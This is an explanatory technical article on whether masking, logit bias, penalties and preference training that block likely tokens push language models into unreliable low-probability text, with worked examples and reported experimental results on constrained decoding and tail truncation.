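# Do vetoes on likely outputs push language models into unreliable low-probability regions?

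## What does it mean to block a likely output, and what is the worry?

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time, by estimating which piece is likely to come next. Often somebody does not want the likeliest piece. A developer may need data in a fixed layout where the model would open with a chatty sentence, and a company may not want its assistant to explain fraud, however probable the explanation is. Both can apply a veto: a decoding rule or training signal that blocks or penalises an output the model would otherwise probably produce. (Decoding is the step that turns the model's probabilities into actual text.)

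When a veto blocks a likely output, the model still has to produce something, so it produces an output to which it had assigned a lower probability. The worry is that less likely outputs are also worse, and that vetoes therefore lead to text that is garbled, overconfident or false.

### How a model generates text

Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. An English token is about four characters long, and "ChatGPT is great!" has six tokens, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Advanced usage*. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a toy vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44,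 "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A real vocabulary has many thousands of tokens, and at most steps nearly all of them are in the tail, meaning they have very low probability.

Always taking the most likely token gives generic, repetitive text, so most systems instead draw each token at random, in proportion to its probability. The system adds the new token to the prefix, which is everything already in the context, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer prefix. Once "all" is in the prefix, the probability of "the" rises to 0.77. A token forced by a rule enters the prefix in the same way as one the model gave a high probability, and it affects every later step.

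A base model is trained only to predict the next token, on vast amounts of text. An instruction-tuned model is trained further on instructions paired with suitable responses, so it tends to answer a question where a base model might just continue the text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is the inverse of the probability the model gives the text, adjusted for length, so lower is better. Calibration is how closely a model's probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur.

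### Where a veto can act

Some vetoes act while the model generates, without changing its weights, and others change the weights during training. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods.

The bluntest tool is a mask, which sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero. OpenAI demonstrates one in a help article on "logit bias", a setting that adds a number to a token's logit. The prompt is "Once upon a", which very probably continues with "time". A bias of -100 on the two tokens for "time" (one includes the space before the word) in effect removes them, and the model continues "midnight dreary, while I pondered, weak and weary", the opening of Poe's "The Raven". A mask can also change at each step to enforce a format, which is called constrained decoding. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) announced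 a feature that uses it in everyday work, to make a model's output fit a layout that the developer has specified in JSON, a common data format.

Banning a single token can block more words than intended. If a model's vocabulary splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", banning the first token also blocks every other word that starts with it. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Antislop* to argue for banning whole phrases. Once a listed phrase such as "voice barely above a whisper" has appeared in full, their sampler goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers its probability and samples again. A softer setting still allows a listed word if its probability remains high enough after the reduction, as with "tapestry" when a user asks for an essay about tapestries.

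A soft penalty makes a token less likely without forbidding it. The frequency penalty in OpenAI's API subtracts a fixed amount from a token's logit for each time the token has already appeared, while the presence penalty subtracts only once, however often the token has appeared. If a product description has used "stylish" three times and the frequency penalty is 0.5, the logit for "stylish" drops by 1.5, which cuts the odds of a fourth use by a factor of about 4.5. OpenAI suggests values between 0.1 and 1 to reduce repetition mildly and warns that values up to 2 can noticeably degrade the text. In mid-2025, Microsoft listed logit bias and both penalties as unsupported on the reasoning models it hosted.

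Nobody has to write a list of forbidden words if a second model can supply the objections. Contrastive decoding works this way. In the form that Wang and colleagues give, the adjusted score of a token is

z⁺ + α(z⁺ − z⁻),

where z⁺ is the token's logit from the model whose output is wanted, z⁻ is its logit from a weaker or unwanted model, and α sets the strength. A token on which the two agree keeps its score. One that the second model scores higher loses ground, even if it was the first model's top choice. DExperts, a method for making text less toxic, uses an "anti-expert" as one of its models, so that an insult the anti-expert finds likely becomes less likely in, for example, a drafted reply to an angry customer.

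Training can build the veto into the model itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Each step widens the gap in probability between the two, relative to a frozen copy of the model made before training. An answer can be as short as a name. Some models name many of their heroines Elara. Paech and colleagues build training examples from openings such as "Once upon a time, Princess", with "Elara" as the rejected continuation and "Nadia" and "Freya" among the preferred ones.

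A trained refusal is often a product of the same kind of preference training. Jurafsky and Martin give the example question "How can I embezzle money?", with an accepted answer that calls embezzlement a felony and declines to help, and a rejected one that begins with fake expense reports. Unlike a bare penalty, this training supplies a complete, ordinary sentence to replace the blocked answer. If the training succeeds, the refusal becomes the most likely output, so it could count as a low-probability output only under the model as it was before training. A mask avoids this ambiguity because the model's own probabilities are still available for comparison.

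### The worry as a chain of claims

*The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues, 2026) states the worry most directly. It considers a checker that rejects any token that would break a programming language's rules. If the checker covers only part of the language, it also rejects valid code, such as a call to a function defined further down. The paper says that blocking the model's natural continuation in this way "pushes the model into low-probability regions of the program space".

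Spelled out for vetoes in general, the argument makes four claims:

1. The veto removes most of the probability at that step.
2. What remains is mainly tail.
3. The model's probabilities in the tail are a poor guide to good text.
4. One bad token spoils what follows.

The worry depends on every step in the chain, and each can fail while the others hold. A ban on "all" after "So long and thanks for" removes 0.44 of the probability, less than half. Once the decoder has rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one, "the" has 0.59, and the text continues with a good word instead of one from the tail. The ban on "time" after "Once upon a" probably does remove most of the probability, but the model then produced a line of Poe. "Midnight" may have been unlikely before the ban, but a model that has seen the poem many times will easily predict the word after it, so a low-probability word does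 not have to lead to unfamiliar text.

There are still reasons to take the last two claims seriously. Jurafsky and Martin note that the tail holds many odd tokens. Each is rare, but together they are probable enough that plain random sampling picks one often enough to produce weird sentences, which is why many systems cut off the tail before sampling. The textbook's account of training also suggests how a forced token could spoil what follows. During pretraining, the model always receives the true preceding words, never its own guesses, a practice called teacher forcing. It therefore gets little direct practice at continuing from its own mistakes. Trouble after a forced token is thus plausible, but only measurement can show how much there is and how long it lasts.

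### Two other ways to go wrong

A veto can make output worse even when the model doesn't choose a token from the low-probability tail. In another of the textbook's examples, the question is who wrote *The Origin of Species*, and "Charles" is the likely first token. If "Charles" is masked, the model might simply continue with "Darwin". It might also continue with "Alfred" and name Alfred Russel Wallace, who arrived at natural selection independently. That answer is fluent, on topic and false. In this imagined case, "Alfred" is a runner-up, meaning a token that is not the likeliest but still has substantial probability. The model may describe Wallace very well, but the veto has removed the right answer and left a plausible wrong one at the top.

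The other explanation is that a rule can block reasoning. Models often do better on a problem when they write out the steps before the answer. If a rule requires the answer immediately, the model can't write those steps, and accuracy can fall even if the permitted tokens are highly probable.

One small example shows how hard it is to tell the explanations apart. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) ask a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x, with a mask that allows only a JSON field containing the answer. The right answer is 14, but the model gives 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, two steps short of the solution, and not a stray token from the tail. Reddy and colleagues blame the forced format. They argue that the model would naturally have begun with something like "The answer is", so the opening brace and quotation marks lead it through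 an unlikely prefix, which shifts the probabilities for the answer. That is the fourth claim in the chain. But 27 also looks like a runner-up, and the format leaves no room for working, which would explain why the model stopped partway.

The explanations predict different things over many cases. If the tail causes the damage, the damage should grow as the feasible mass (the total probability the model gives to the tokens still allowed) shrinks, and some of the output should look strange. If the errors are runner-up errors, they should read smoothly and come from among the model's leading candidates. If the model has lost room to reason, letting it write out its working before the format begins should repair the answers. But a draft that contains the answer can also make the format's tokens more likely, so an improvement could also fit the tail explanation.

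Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, object that comparisons of masked and unmasked generation often also change the prompt or the expected output format. A drop in accuracy could then come from the different instructions rather than the veto.

### What would count as damage

Coherent text is grammatical, keeps to its subject, and does not contradict itself or fall into loops. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) had human raters score texts from 1 to 5 for quality alone, so a well-written text could score well even if it violated the veto. Paech and colleagues instead used a language model as the judge, with a rubric that covers formatting, coherence, repetition and overall quality. That is cheaper, but the score then depends on which qualities the judging model scores highly. Perplexity is cheaper still but easy to misread.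 A model's perplexity on its own vetoed text is almost bound to rise, because the veto removes tokens the model had rated likely, so the rise confirms that the veto had an effect but is not evidence that the text got worse.

To measure calibration, researchers group a model's answers by the probability attached to them and count how many in each group are right. About 80 per cent of the answers given a probability of 80 per cent should be correct, and the expected calibration error is the average gap between probability and accuracy across groups. The probability can be the one the model assigns to its tokens or one it states in words, and the two may differ. Masks complicate the measurement because they rescale the token probabilities. The ban on "all" raises "the" from 0.33 to 0.59 without making "the" a better continuation, so reading the rescaled figure as confidence overstates how sure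 the model was. A calibration result under a mask therefore means little unless we know whether it used the original or the rescaled probabilities.

Factual accuracy is the share of answers or statements that are true. A common test is MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 areas that include medicine, law and mathematics, although public questions can leak into training data and inflate the scores. Accuracy has to be measured separately from coherence because, as Jurafsky and Martin point out, training a model to produce predictable, coherent text does nothing to ensure that the text is true. A response can also be coherent and true without answering the question. *Controlling GPT-3 with Logit Bias*, an article about an early OpenAI model, describes prompting the model for the capital of France with a penalty on the tokens for "Paris" and getting the response that France is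 a country. A multiple-choice test would not have caught this problem, because it would not have included a non-answer among the options.

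## Where does the probability go when tokens are masked?

After a mask, the decoder renormalises, which means that it rescales the surviving probabilities to sum to one. If p(y) is the model's probability for an allowed token y, its new probability is

q(y) = p(y) / α,

where α is the feasible mass, the total probability of the allowed tokens. The decoder divides every survivor by the same α, so the survivors keep their relative odds. A token that was three times as likely as another before the ban is still three times as likely afterwards. Most of the blocked probability therefore goes to whichever tokens already had most of the rest, and usually that means the runner-up.

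Banning the most likely token gives the tail a large share of the probability only when little else was likely. The table compares two steps before and after such a ban. Both steps have the same tail, whose tokens together hold 2 per cent of the probability before the ban.

| | Peaked step, before | Peaked step, after | Flat step, before | Flat step, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest token | 0.90 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
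| Runner-up | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Third token | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.467 |
| Whole tail | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.033 |

The ban makes a tail token ten times as likely at the peaked step, but less than twice as likely at the flat step. The difference matters more when bans recur. Over 20 peaked steps, the chance of drawing at least one tail token is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 per cent. Over 20 flat steps it is about 49 per cent, compared with 33 per cent without a ban. These figures assume that the decoder draws at random from all allowed tokens. A decoder that always takes the most likely allowed token would pick the runner-up at both steps and never reach the tail.

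KL divergence measures how far the mask has moved the distribution. It is the average, over draws from the altered distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio q/p. At a masked step that ratio is 1/α for every allowed token, so the divergence is log(1/α). In base 2, this is 3.3 bits at the peaked step and 0.74 bits at the flat one. Reddy and colleagues point out that, of all the distributions that use only allowed tokens, the renormalised one has the smallest divergence from the model's own.

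However, feasible mass does not show whether the decoder will choose a runner-up or a token from the tail. Suppose the banned token had a probability of 0.90. If a single runner-up had the other 0.10, the decoder would have to choose it. If thousands of tail tokens shared that 0.10 instead, the decoder would have to choose one of them. In both cases, the feasible mass is 0.10 and the divergence is 3.3 bits. A low feasible mass therefore supports the claim that a veto removes most of the probability, but not that the rest is mainly in the tail.

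### From one step to a whole text

Over a sequence, the costs of the steps add up. The divergence of the masked text from the model's own is the expected value of

log(1/α₁) + log(1/α₂) + … + log(1/α_T),

where α_t is the feasible mass at step t. It is an expectation because each token changes the prefix, and so changes the feasible mass at later steps. Twenty peaked steps cost 66 bits and twenty flat ones about 15.

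Reddy and colleagues plot the feasible mass for the algebra problem in which the model had to answer inside a JSON field. The format allows only about 1 per cent of the vocabulary. The feasible mass stays below 0.53 at every token and is close to zero for the first few. When a format allows exactly one token, the feasible mass is the model's probability for that token, so punctuation alone can produce a large divergence. If the model gives an opening brace a probability of 0.001, forcing the brace adds about 10 bits to the divergence, even though a brace is a valid start to a JSON object.

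The masked probability of a complete text is the model's probability divided by the product of the feasible masses at each step, so texts that pass through steps with little feasible mass gain the most. Melcer and colleagues give the example of a model that starts with A or B with equal probability and, after an A, writes B once in 10,000 times and another A otherwise. If the string AA is banned, the decoder still starts with A half the time, but it then has to write B. The string AB, which the model would have produced once in 20,000 attempts, now makes up half of the output.

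### Masking each step is not the same as conditioning on the rule

Someone who wants JSON usually wants the model's own distribution conditioned on the whole text being valid JSON. Conditioning divides the probability of every valid text by the same number C, the total probability the model gives to valid texts, so valid texts keep their odds relative to each other. Masking preserves relative odds only between the allowed tokens at each step.

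*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between masking and conditioning with five-bit strings that may start with 0 only if all five bits are 0. Seventeen strings are valid: 00000 and the sixteen that start with 1. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works through the example for a model that gives each of the 32 possible strings a probability of 1/32. Conditioning on validity gives each valid string a probability of 1/17. Masking allows either bit first, since both can begin a valid string, and the decoder picks each half the time. After a 0, the mask forces the other four bits to be 0, so 00000 has a probability of 1/2. That is more than eight times its probability under conditioning, while each string that starts with 1 keeps its original 1/32.

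The mask removes nothing on the path of a string that starts with 1, so these strings add no divergence from the original model. The string 00000 passes through four steps with a feasible mass of 1/2, and each step adds one bit, for a total of 4 bits. Masking produces 00000 half the time, so its average divergence is 2 bits. Conditioning raises the probability of every valid string from 1/32 to 1/17, which gives a divergence of log₂(32/17), or 0.91 bits, 1.09 bits less than masking.

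Park and colleagues derive an identity that explains the excess:

divergence of masking from the model = divergence of masking from conditioning + log(1/C).

Here C is 17/32, and the last term is the 0.91 bits. The rule itself accounts for this amount, which is the minimum for any method that always obeys it. The other 1.09 bits come from choosing the first bit without considering what could follow it.

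Park and colleagues found the same problem with a real model. When they prompted Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct for a binary string ending in 1, about 90 per cent of its outputs did. When they masked its output to enforce the five-bit rule, only 30 per cent did, because the decoder often started with 0, after which the rule allowed only 00000. In the distribution they sketch for this example, 0 has a probability of 0.45 as the first token, but the only valid string that starts with it has a probability below one in a hundred million. So a decoder can produce an extremely improbable string after choosing a likely first token.

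*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) and *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) both prove that masking and conditioning agree at a given step exactly when every allowed token has the same survival probability. This is the chance that the model, writing freely after that token, would finish with a valid text. The second paper calls it future validity. To condition correctly, a decoder would multiply each allowed token's probability by its survival probability and then renormalise. Masking in effect treats every survival probability as 1. In the five-bit example, survival is certain after a 1 and has a probability of 1/16 after a 0, so conditioning turns the even split into the correct 16 to 1 in favour of 1. *Attention Meets Reachability* also bounds masking's error at one step by the logarithm of the ratio between the highest and lowest survival probabilities.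 In the example, the bound is 4 bits and the actual error is 1.09 bits.

A ban at a single position therefore causes no excess, because no allowed token can lead to a later violation. A standing ban can cause excess, for example when a developer bans "time" throughout a fairy tale. A model conditioned on the ban would seldom begin with "Once upon a", because the original model nearly always continues that phrase with "time". A mask doesn't change the probabilities of "Once", "upon" and "a", and acts only on the next token, where almost all the probability is on "time".

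The gap between masking and correct conditioning can be very large. Nie and colleagues measured it as total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no overlap. Masking Qwen3-8B gave a distance of 0.996 for strings of 16 balanced brackets nested at most three deep. For small JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. Nie and colleagues chose languages in which they could enumerate every valid string, so the figures show that the distortion can be severe but don't measure its size in a typical JSON reply.

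### Ways to recover the model's own distribution

The simplest method, rejection sampling, lets the model write freely and discards every text that breaks the rule. The remaining texts follow the conditioned distribution exactly. The expected number of attempts is 1/C, which is about two for the five-bit rule but about ten million for Qwen3-8B to write a valid bracket string. Melcer and colleagues note that if each token has a fixed chance of breaking the rule, the chance of a clean text shrinks exponentially with length. With a 5 per cent risk per token, a 200-token text would take about 28,500 attempts.

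*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) keeps the exactness of rejection sampling but rules out whole groups of invalid continuations as it samples, so that it does not repeat them. In a small efficiency trial by Özgü and colleagues, the method still rejected 44 to 62 per cent of its attempts.

Park and colleagues' own method, adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp), begins as ordinary masking. After each finished sample, it adds up the probability that the model had put on forbidden tokens along the path and lowers its estimate of the survival probability for each prefix on that path. After a single 00000, for example, its estimate for an opening 0 is very low. The estimates converge on the true values as samples accumulate, but this can be slow. On some of Park and colleagues' programming problems, the distribution had barely improved after 2,000 samples. Özgü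 and colleagues were limited to 100 samples per grammar (the set of rules that defines valid output), and ASAp was on average about twice as far from the target as plain masking. On a full grammar for the database language SQL, it took about 84 minutes to produce one sample.

Approximately aligned decoding, by Melcer and colleagues, is a compromise between masking and ASAp. When a text breaks the rule, masking deletes only the offending token, while ASAp returns to the beginning. Approximately aligned decoding goes back a random distance, most often to a recent step where the model had several good options. It decides how much to keep using a test from speculative decoding, a technique in which a large model checks tokens drafted by a small one.

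Melcer and colleagues first compared the methods on a simulated model that writes three letters, each equally likely to be A, B or C. When they forbade every string starting with A except AAC, masking diverged from the correct distribution by 0.38 nats (one nat is 1.44 bits), approximately aligned decoding by 0.15 and ASAp by almost zero. The extra computation was small here, but it grows quickly when nearly every continuation breaks the rule.

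Another approach is to generate several texts at once and select among them as they grow. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Tan and colleagues, 2023) proposed this for language models, using about as much computation as beam search, an older method that also keeps several candidates. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) developed it for code and other formal outputs. The algorithm extends each partial text, called a particle, in masked steps, and at every step it multiplies the particle's weight by the feasible mass. Occasionally it resamples, copying particles with high weights and dropping those with low ones.

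The weights exactly undo the distortion, because masking divides a text's probability by the product of its feasible masses and the weight multiplies it by the same product. In the five-bit example, the particle 00000 finishes with a weight of 1/16, and every string starting with 1 has a weight of 1. The two groups are equally common, so 00000 gets 1/17 of the total weight, which is its correct probability. This correction holds on average over many particles. With few particles, the algorithm can only choose among the texts it has sampled, and Loula and colleagues note that the number needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the divergence between masking and the target.

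The remaining option is to estimate survival probabilities in advance. Nie and colleagues prove that computing them exactly for grammars in general is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a class of counting problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. Estimates that take little compute vary in quality. In another of their bracket tests, where masking was 0.418 from the target, looking one token ahead reduced the distance only to 0.359, while an exact calculation, possible because brackets are simple, reduced it to 0.014. Looking one token ahead can even make results worse for small JSON formats.

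Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, train a hidden Markov model, a much simpler statistical model, to imitate the language model. They can calculate the hidden Markov model's chance of reaching a valid ending exactly, and they use the result to guide the particles. Generation takes 3 to 10 times as long as it does without constraints, depending on the size of the hidden Markov model, whereas masking alone adds about 8 per cent.

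Özgü and colleagues get their estimate from the parser, which masking already needs to track the output's position in the grammar. They let the language model write 1,000 texts freely, record the parser's state at each token, and train a small classifier to predict from that state and the next token whether the finished text will be valid. During generation, they use this prediction to adjust the probabilities of the allowed tokens. On 14 grammars for a bit-manipulation task, the correction brought the distribution four to five times closer to the target than masking did. The simplest full version took 2.5 seconds per text, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. On text-to-SQL, the correction improved on masking for three of the four queries tested.

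However, that result doesn't cover the very improbable outputs that the worry is about. Özgü and colleagues compare the distributions only over valid texts that appeared among 1,000 unconstrained samples from the model. A string like Mixtral's 00000 would never appear there, so the comparison can't show how often masking produces it. It shows only how well a method preserves the model's preferences among its usual outputs.

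### Does quality return with the distribution?

These methods can test whether distorting the model's distribution lowers quality, because they enforce the same rule on the same model and change only how closely the output follows the model's own relative probabilities for valid texts. If quality recovers when the output follows those probabilities again, the distortion caused the loss.

The clearest recovery of quality comes from bans on letters. Melcer and colleagues asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to do five simple writing tasks, such as describing elephants, without using a given vowel. Free generation broke the rule in all 25 texts but scored 4.68 out of 5 for quality. Masking scored 3.56. Approximately aligned decoding scored 4.52, recovering most of the loss, but took about four times the computation.

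The misspellings in the masked texts show what went wrong. Instructions for tying a tie, written without the letter I, give measurements in "unches", and a history of artificial intelligence, written without the letter A, mentions "computionl modeles". The decoder had begun a word that it could not finish without the banned letter, or had lost the natural spelling partway, and masking cannot go back and change earlier tokens. The averages are rough, with 25 texts per method and one rater per text, but such misspellings are hard to attribute to a rater's taste. ASAp scored only 1.72 because it usually ran out of its allowance of 2,000 model calls after a few tokens; one of its complete answers was "History of Intelligence".

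Improving on masking brings smaller gains in code and database queries. Melcer and colleagues also used a checker to stop the code model StarCoder2 from calling functions that do not exist. On the one-fifth of tasks where the methods gave different outputs, the larger version of the model solved 21.4 per cent at the first attempt without constraints, 22.1 per cent with masking and 25.9 per cent with approximately aligned decoding. Over the whole benchmark, the figures were 30.6, 30.8 and 31.6 per cent. Masking did not lower the solve rate, but it missed most of the small gain that approximately aligned decoding achieved.

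Loula and colleagues found a similar pattern when Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct turned questions into SQL. Free generation was right 53.1 per cent of the time, masking 55.9 per cent, and reweighting with ten particles 59.7 per cent. Masking also beat free generation in their other two tasks with a grammar, designing molecules and writing formal goals for a planning program. Reweighting brought a further gain for molecules but no significant change for goals. They call the gains from reweighting modest and suggest that the distortion may be milder in formal tasks than in ordinary prose. But they found that accuracy improved as the output distribution moved closer to the target. Of their four tasks, SQL showed the largest improvement from masking to reweighting on both measures.

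Dang and colleagues tested function calling, in which a model must name the right function and fill in its arguments. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 66.4 per cent with masking, 69.7 with 16 reweighted particles, and 71.6 when the hidden Markov model also guided the particles. Part of the last improvement may come from the guided method's guarantee of a finished output. Even with 16 particles, nearly 5 per cent of the masked method's outputs were invalid, because a mask that checks only whether a text could still become valid may let it run on until it hits the length limit. With a single particle, the guided method scored 66.5 per cent, almost the same as masking.

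A more faithful distribution does not always give better answers, because it helps only if the model tends to give good answers in the first place. In Park and colleagues' tests, ASAp produced correct programs 38 per cent more often than masking on bit-manipulation problems, but 73 per cent less often on text-manipulation problems that both could solve. Results varied enormously between individual problems. On one where ASAp converged quickly, 1,588 of its 2,000 samples were correct, against 12 for masking. On another where it converged slowly, 69 were correct, against 363 for masking. In the second case, the distortion from masking happened to favour the model's most likely output.

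Distortion thus accounts for much of the damage when a ban repeatedly interrupts ordinary prose, as a ban on a vowel does. In the formal tasks, it accounts for at most a few percentage points on average, and masking often gave better results than no veto.

### What no correction can repair

Even perfect conditioning does not remove the log(1/C) term, which is 23 bits for the bracket strings, where C is about one in ten million. The best possible decoder would reproduce the model's preferences among texts that the model hardly ever writes, and those preferences may not be reliable.

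However, C measures only how rare valid texts are under the model, so a small C does not prove that the text is bad. The model also never obeyed the vowel bans when writing freely, but careful decoding still produced texts that raters liked nearly as much as unrestricted ones. The model could write good English without the letter A once the decoder let it choose different words.

Better sampling also cannot fix errors that the model makes while following the rule, whether it lacks room to reason or falls back on a wrong runner-up. In the algebra example, where the model answered 27 instead of 14, the format dictates every token before the answer. Masking and conditioning agree at those steps because only one token is legal. They could differ at the answer only if the model were more likely to close the JSON object properly after one number than after another, so exact conditioning would probably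 return 27 too. In the imagined example that bans "Charles" as the first word of an answer about *The Origin of Species*, masking is already exact if the ban covers only that position, so exact conditioning would leave "Alfred" just as likely.

Raising C requires changing the model's probabilities instead of sampling from them more carefully. *GrammarRL* (2026) changes them through training. The model generates candidates under the mask, and its weights are updated using a reward for each complete output and a KL divergence penalty that keeps it close to a frozen copy of the original. Reddy and colleagues keep the weights fixed and change the prefix, by letting the model write an unconstrained draft before the mask applies.

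## Is the low-probability part of the distribution really unreliable?

The claim that the tail is unreliable can mean three things. The tail as a whole may have more probability than it should. A nonsensical tail token may have more probability than a sensible one. Or a tail token may make the rest of the text worse once it is in the prefix.

A model can give tail tokens the right total probability but rank them badly. If tail tokens should make up 2 per cent of a text, for example, a model could give them exactly 2 per cent but divide it evenly between apt, unusual words and fragments of computer code. The ranking often matters more for vetoes, because when a mask leaves only tail tokens, renormalising cancels any error in their total probability and the ranking determines which token is likely to be chosen.

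### Why most decoders cut off the tail

The phrase "unreliable tail" comes from *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019). For the paper, GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, wrote 5,000 passages that continued the openings of web pages. When the decoder drew from the full distribution, the text drifted into nonsense. For example, a news story about stranded whales later reported a "umidauda migration", apparently of birds.

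The model's perplexity was 22.73 on these samples and 12.38 on human text. This difference is meaningful because no veto caused it. If the model matched human writing perfectly, its own samples would be as predictable to it, on average, as human text. Holtzman and colleagues attributed the difference to the tail, which had too much probability in total.

Their remedy, nucleus or top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then renormalises those probabilities. With p at 0.95, perplexity fell to 13.13, close to that of human text. The score on a measure that combines human judgements with the model's probabilities rose from 0.67 to 0.97. Like a veto, this truncation masks tokens, but it removes unlikely ones rather than likely ones.

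Other methods draw the line elsewhere:

- Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens, such as the 50 likeliest.
- Min-p keeps every token that has at least a set fraction of the top token's probability.
- Epsilon-sampling keeps every token above a fixed floor, such as 0.0003.
- Eta-sampling also uses a floor, but lowers it when many continuations are plausible.
- P-less sampling, from Tan, Wu and Howard (2025), in *p-less Sampling*, sets the floor at the sum of the squared probabilities, which is the chance that two independent draws would give the same token.

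The choice of cutoff matters most at high temperature, which flattens the distribution and so moves probability into the tail. Tan and colleagues show that top-p and min-p then admit many more unlikely tokens, whereas the p-less cutoff depends on the shape of the whole flattened distribution.

Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, offer an explanation of why the tail contains bad tokens at all. Training penalises a model by −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. The penalty grows without limit as p approaches zero, so it pays to hedge by giving every word a little probability. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) adds that softmax leaves no alternative, because it can't output an exact zero. Hewitt and colleagues model the result as a mixture:

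model's distribution = λ × true distribution + (1 − λ) × nearly uniform distribution,

where λ is close to 1. Truncation then tries to undo the smoothing by guessing which words have a true probability above zero.

Their demonstration uses a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the previous four by counting what followed them in its training text. Smoothed with a uniform distribution, the model writes fluently until it draws a word that never followed the preceding four. The next four-word history is then also new, so the model can only draw from the uniform distribution, and a medical sentence ends in "Volvo compositionsbackground prostate". The harm is clear here, but a 5-gram model can't generalise from similar phrases or use earlier context. A neural model can do both, so the demonstration makes derailment plausible but doesn't measure it in modern systems.

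Hewitt and colleagues also show that truncation can remove good words. After "My name", GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps only "is" and discards "was", which is also good English. The same problem occurs after "Donald", where "Trump" has a probability of 0.96. If a veto bans "is" after "My name", the remaining tokens have a total probability of only 0.04, yet "was" is among the most likely of them.

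At other steps, a good word may have a tiny probability because many other words would also fit. Top-p sampling with GPT-2 allows over ten thousand continuations of "The". Eta-sampling adjusts for such steps by setting its probability floor at the smaller of ε and √ε × exp(−h), where h is the entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread. With ε at 0.0009, the floor after "My name" stays at 0.0009. It drops to 0.000015 when the entropy equals that of an even choice among 2,000 words. Human raters found long documents written with eta-sampling more plausible than those written with top-p.

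### Why the ranking can be wrong

Hedging explains why bad tokens have some probability, but not why they sometimes have more than good ones. One possible cause is the softmax bottleneck. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) uses it to explain why truncation works. A model summarises the prefix as d numbers, and a fixed matrix turns these into one logit for each token in the vocabulary. Since d is much smaller than the vocabulary, the logits can't all move independently, so raising a good token's logit may also raise an unsuitable token's.

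The matrix of the model's log-probabilities, with a row for each token and a column for each prefix, has rank at most d + 1. If the matrix of true log-probabilities has a higher rank, the model must get some of them wrong.

Finlayson and colleagues prove that a cut-off can still guarantee that every token it keeps has a true probability above zero. Suppose the model gives every token at least 95 per cent of its true probability. Probabilities sum to one, so any token can gain at most 0.05 from the others. A token whose true probability is zero therefore gets at most 0.05 from the model, and keeping only tokens above 0.05 excludes it. In general, if the model underestimates log-probabilities by at most δ, the safe threshold is 1 − exp(−δ).

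The guarantee applies only above the threshold. Below it, good and bad tokens may appear in any order. After the prefix "Taylor", GPT-2 XL ranks some implausible tokens above many plausible ones, so any threshold that removes the implausible tokens also removes those plausible ones. Finlayson and colleagues use the output matrix to identify tokens whose probabilities the bottleneck could have inflated. In pilot experiments, their method beat ordinary thresholds when the decoder stayed close to the most likely tokens.

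Testing the ranking directly is difficult because nobody knows the true probabilities of English. In *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022), LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell avoided this problem by making an artificial language. They trained one GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its output as the language, so they could calculate the exact probability of any sentence. They then trained new models on a million sentences from this language and tested them on half a million others.

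The new models gave the test sentences too little probability, especially the rare ones. They gave too much to sentences that LeBrun and colleagues had deliberately garbled, rather than to the most common ones. More training data reduced the underestimation but didn't eliminate it.

This is the best evidence here that language models distribute probability wrongly among unlikely text, although it comes from small, early models and concerns whole sentences, not single tokens. It also shows how the total probability of unlikely text could look right even when the ranking is wrong, because giving too little probability to good rare text and too much to bad text may partly cancel out.

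*Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a numerical weakness in the low-probability tail. Reinforcement learning often uses one program to generate text quickly and another to compute the training updates, and rounding differences make the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. If no logit differs by more than ε, the log-probability of a token with probability p differs by at most about 2ε(1 − p). This bound rises from near zero for an almost certain token to near 2ε for a very unlikely one.

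The errors are also biased. A rare token is more likely to be drawn when a rounding error has raised its probability, so the tail tokens in a sample tend to be ones whose probability the fast program overestimates. These errors add up in texts with several such tokens and can destabilise training.

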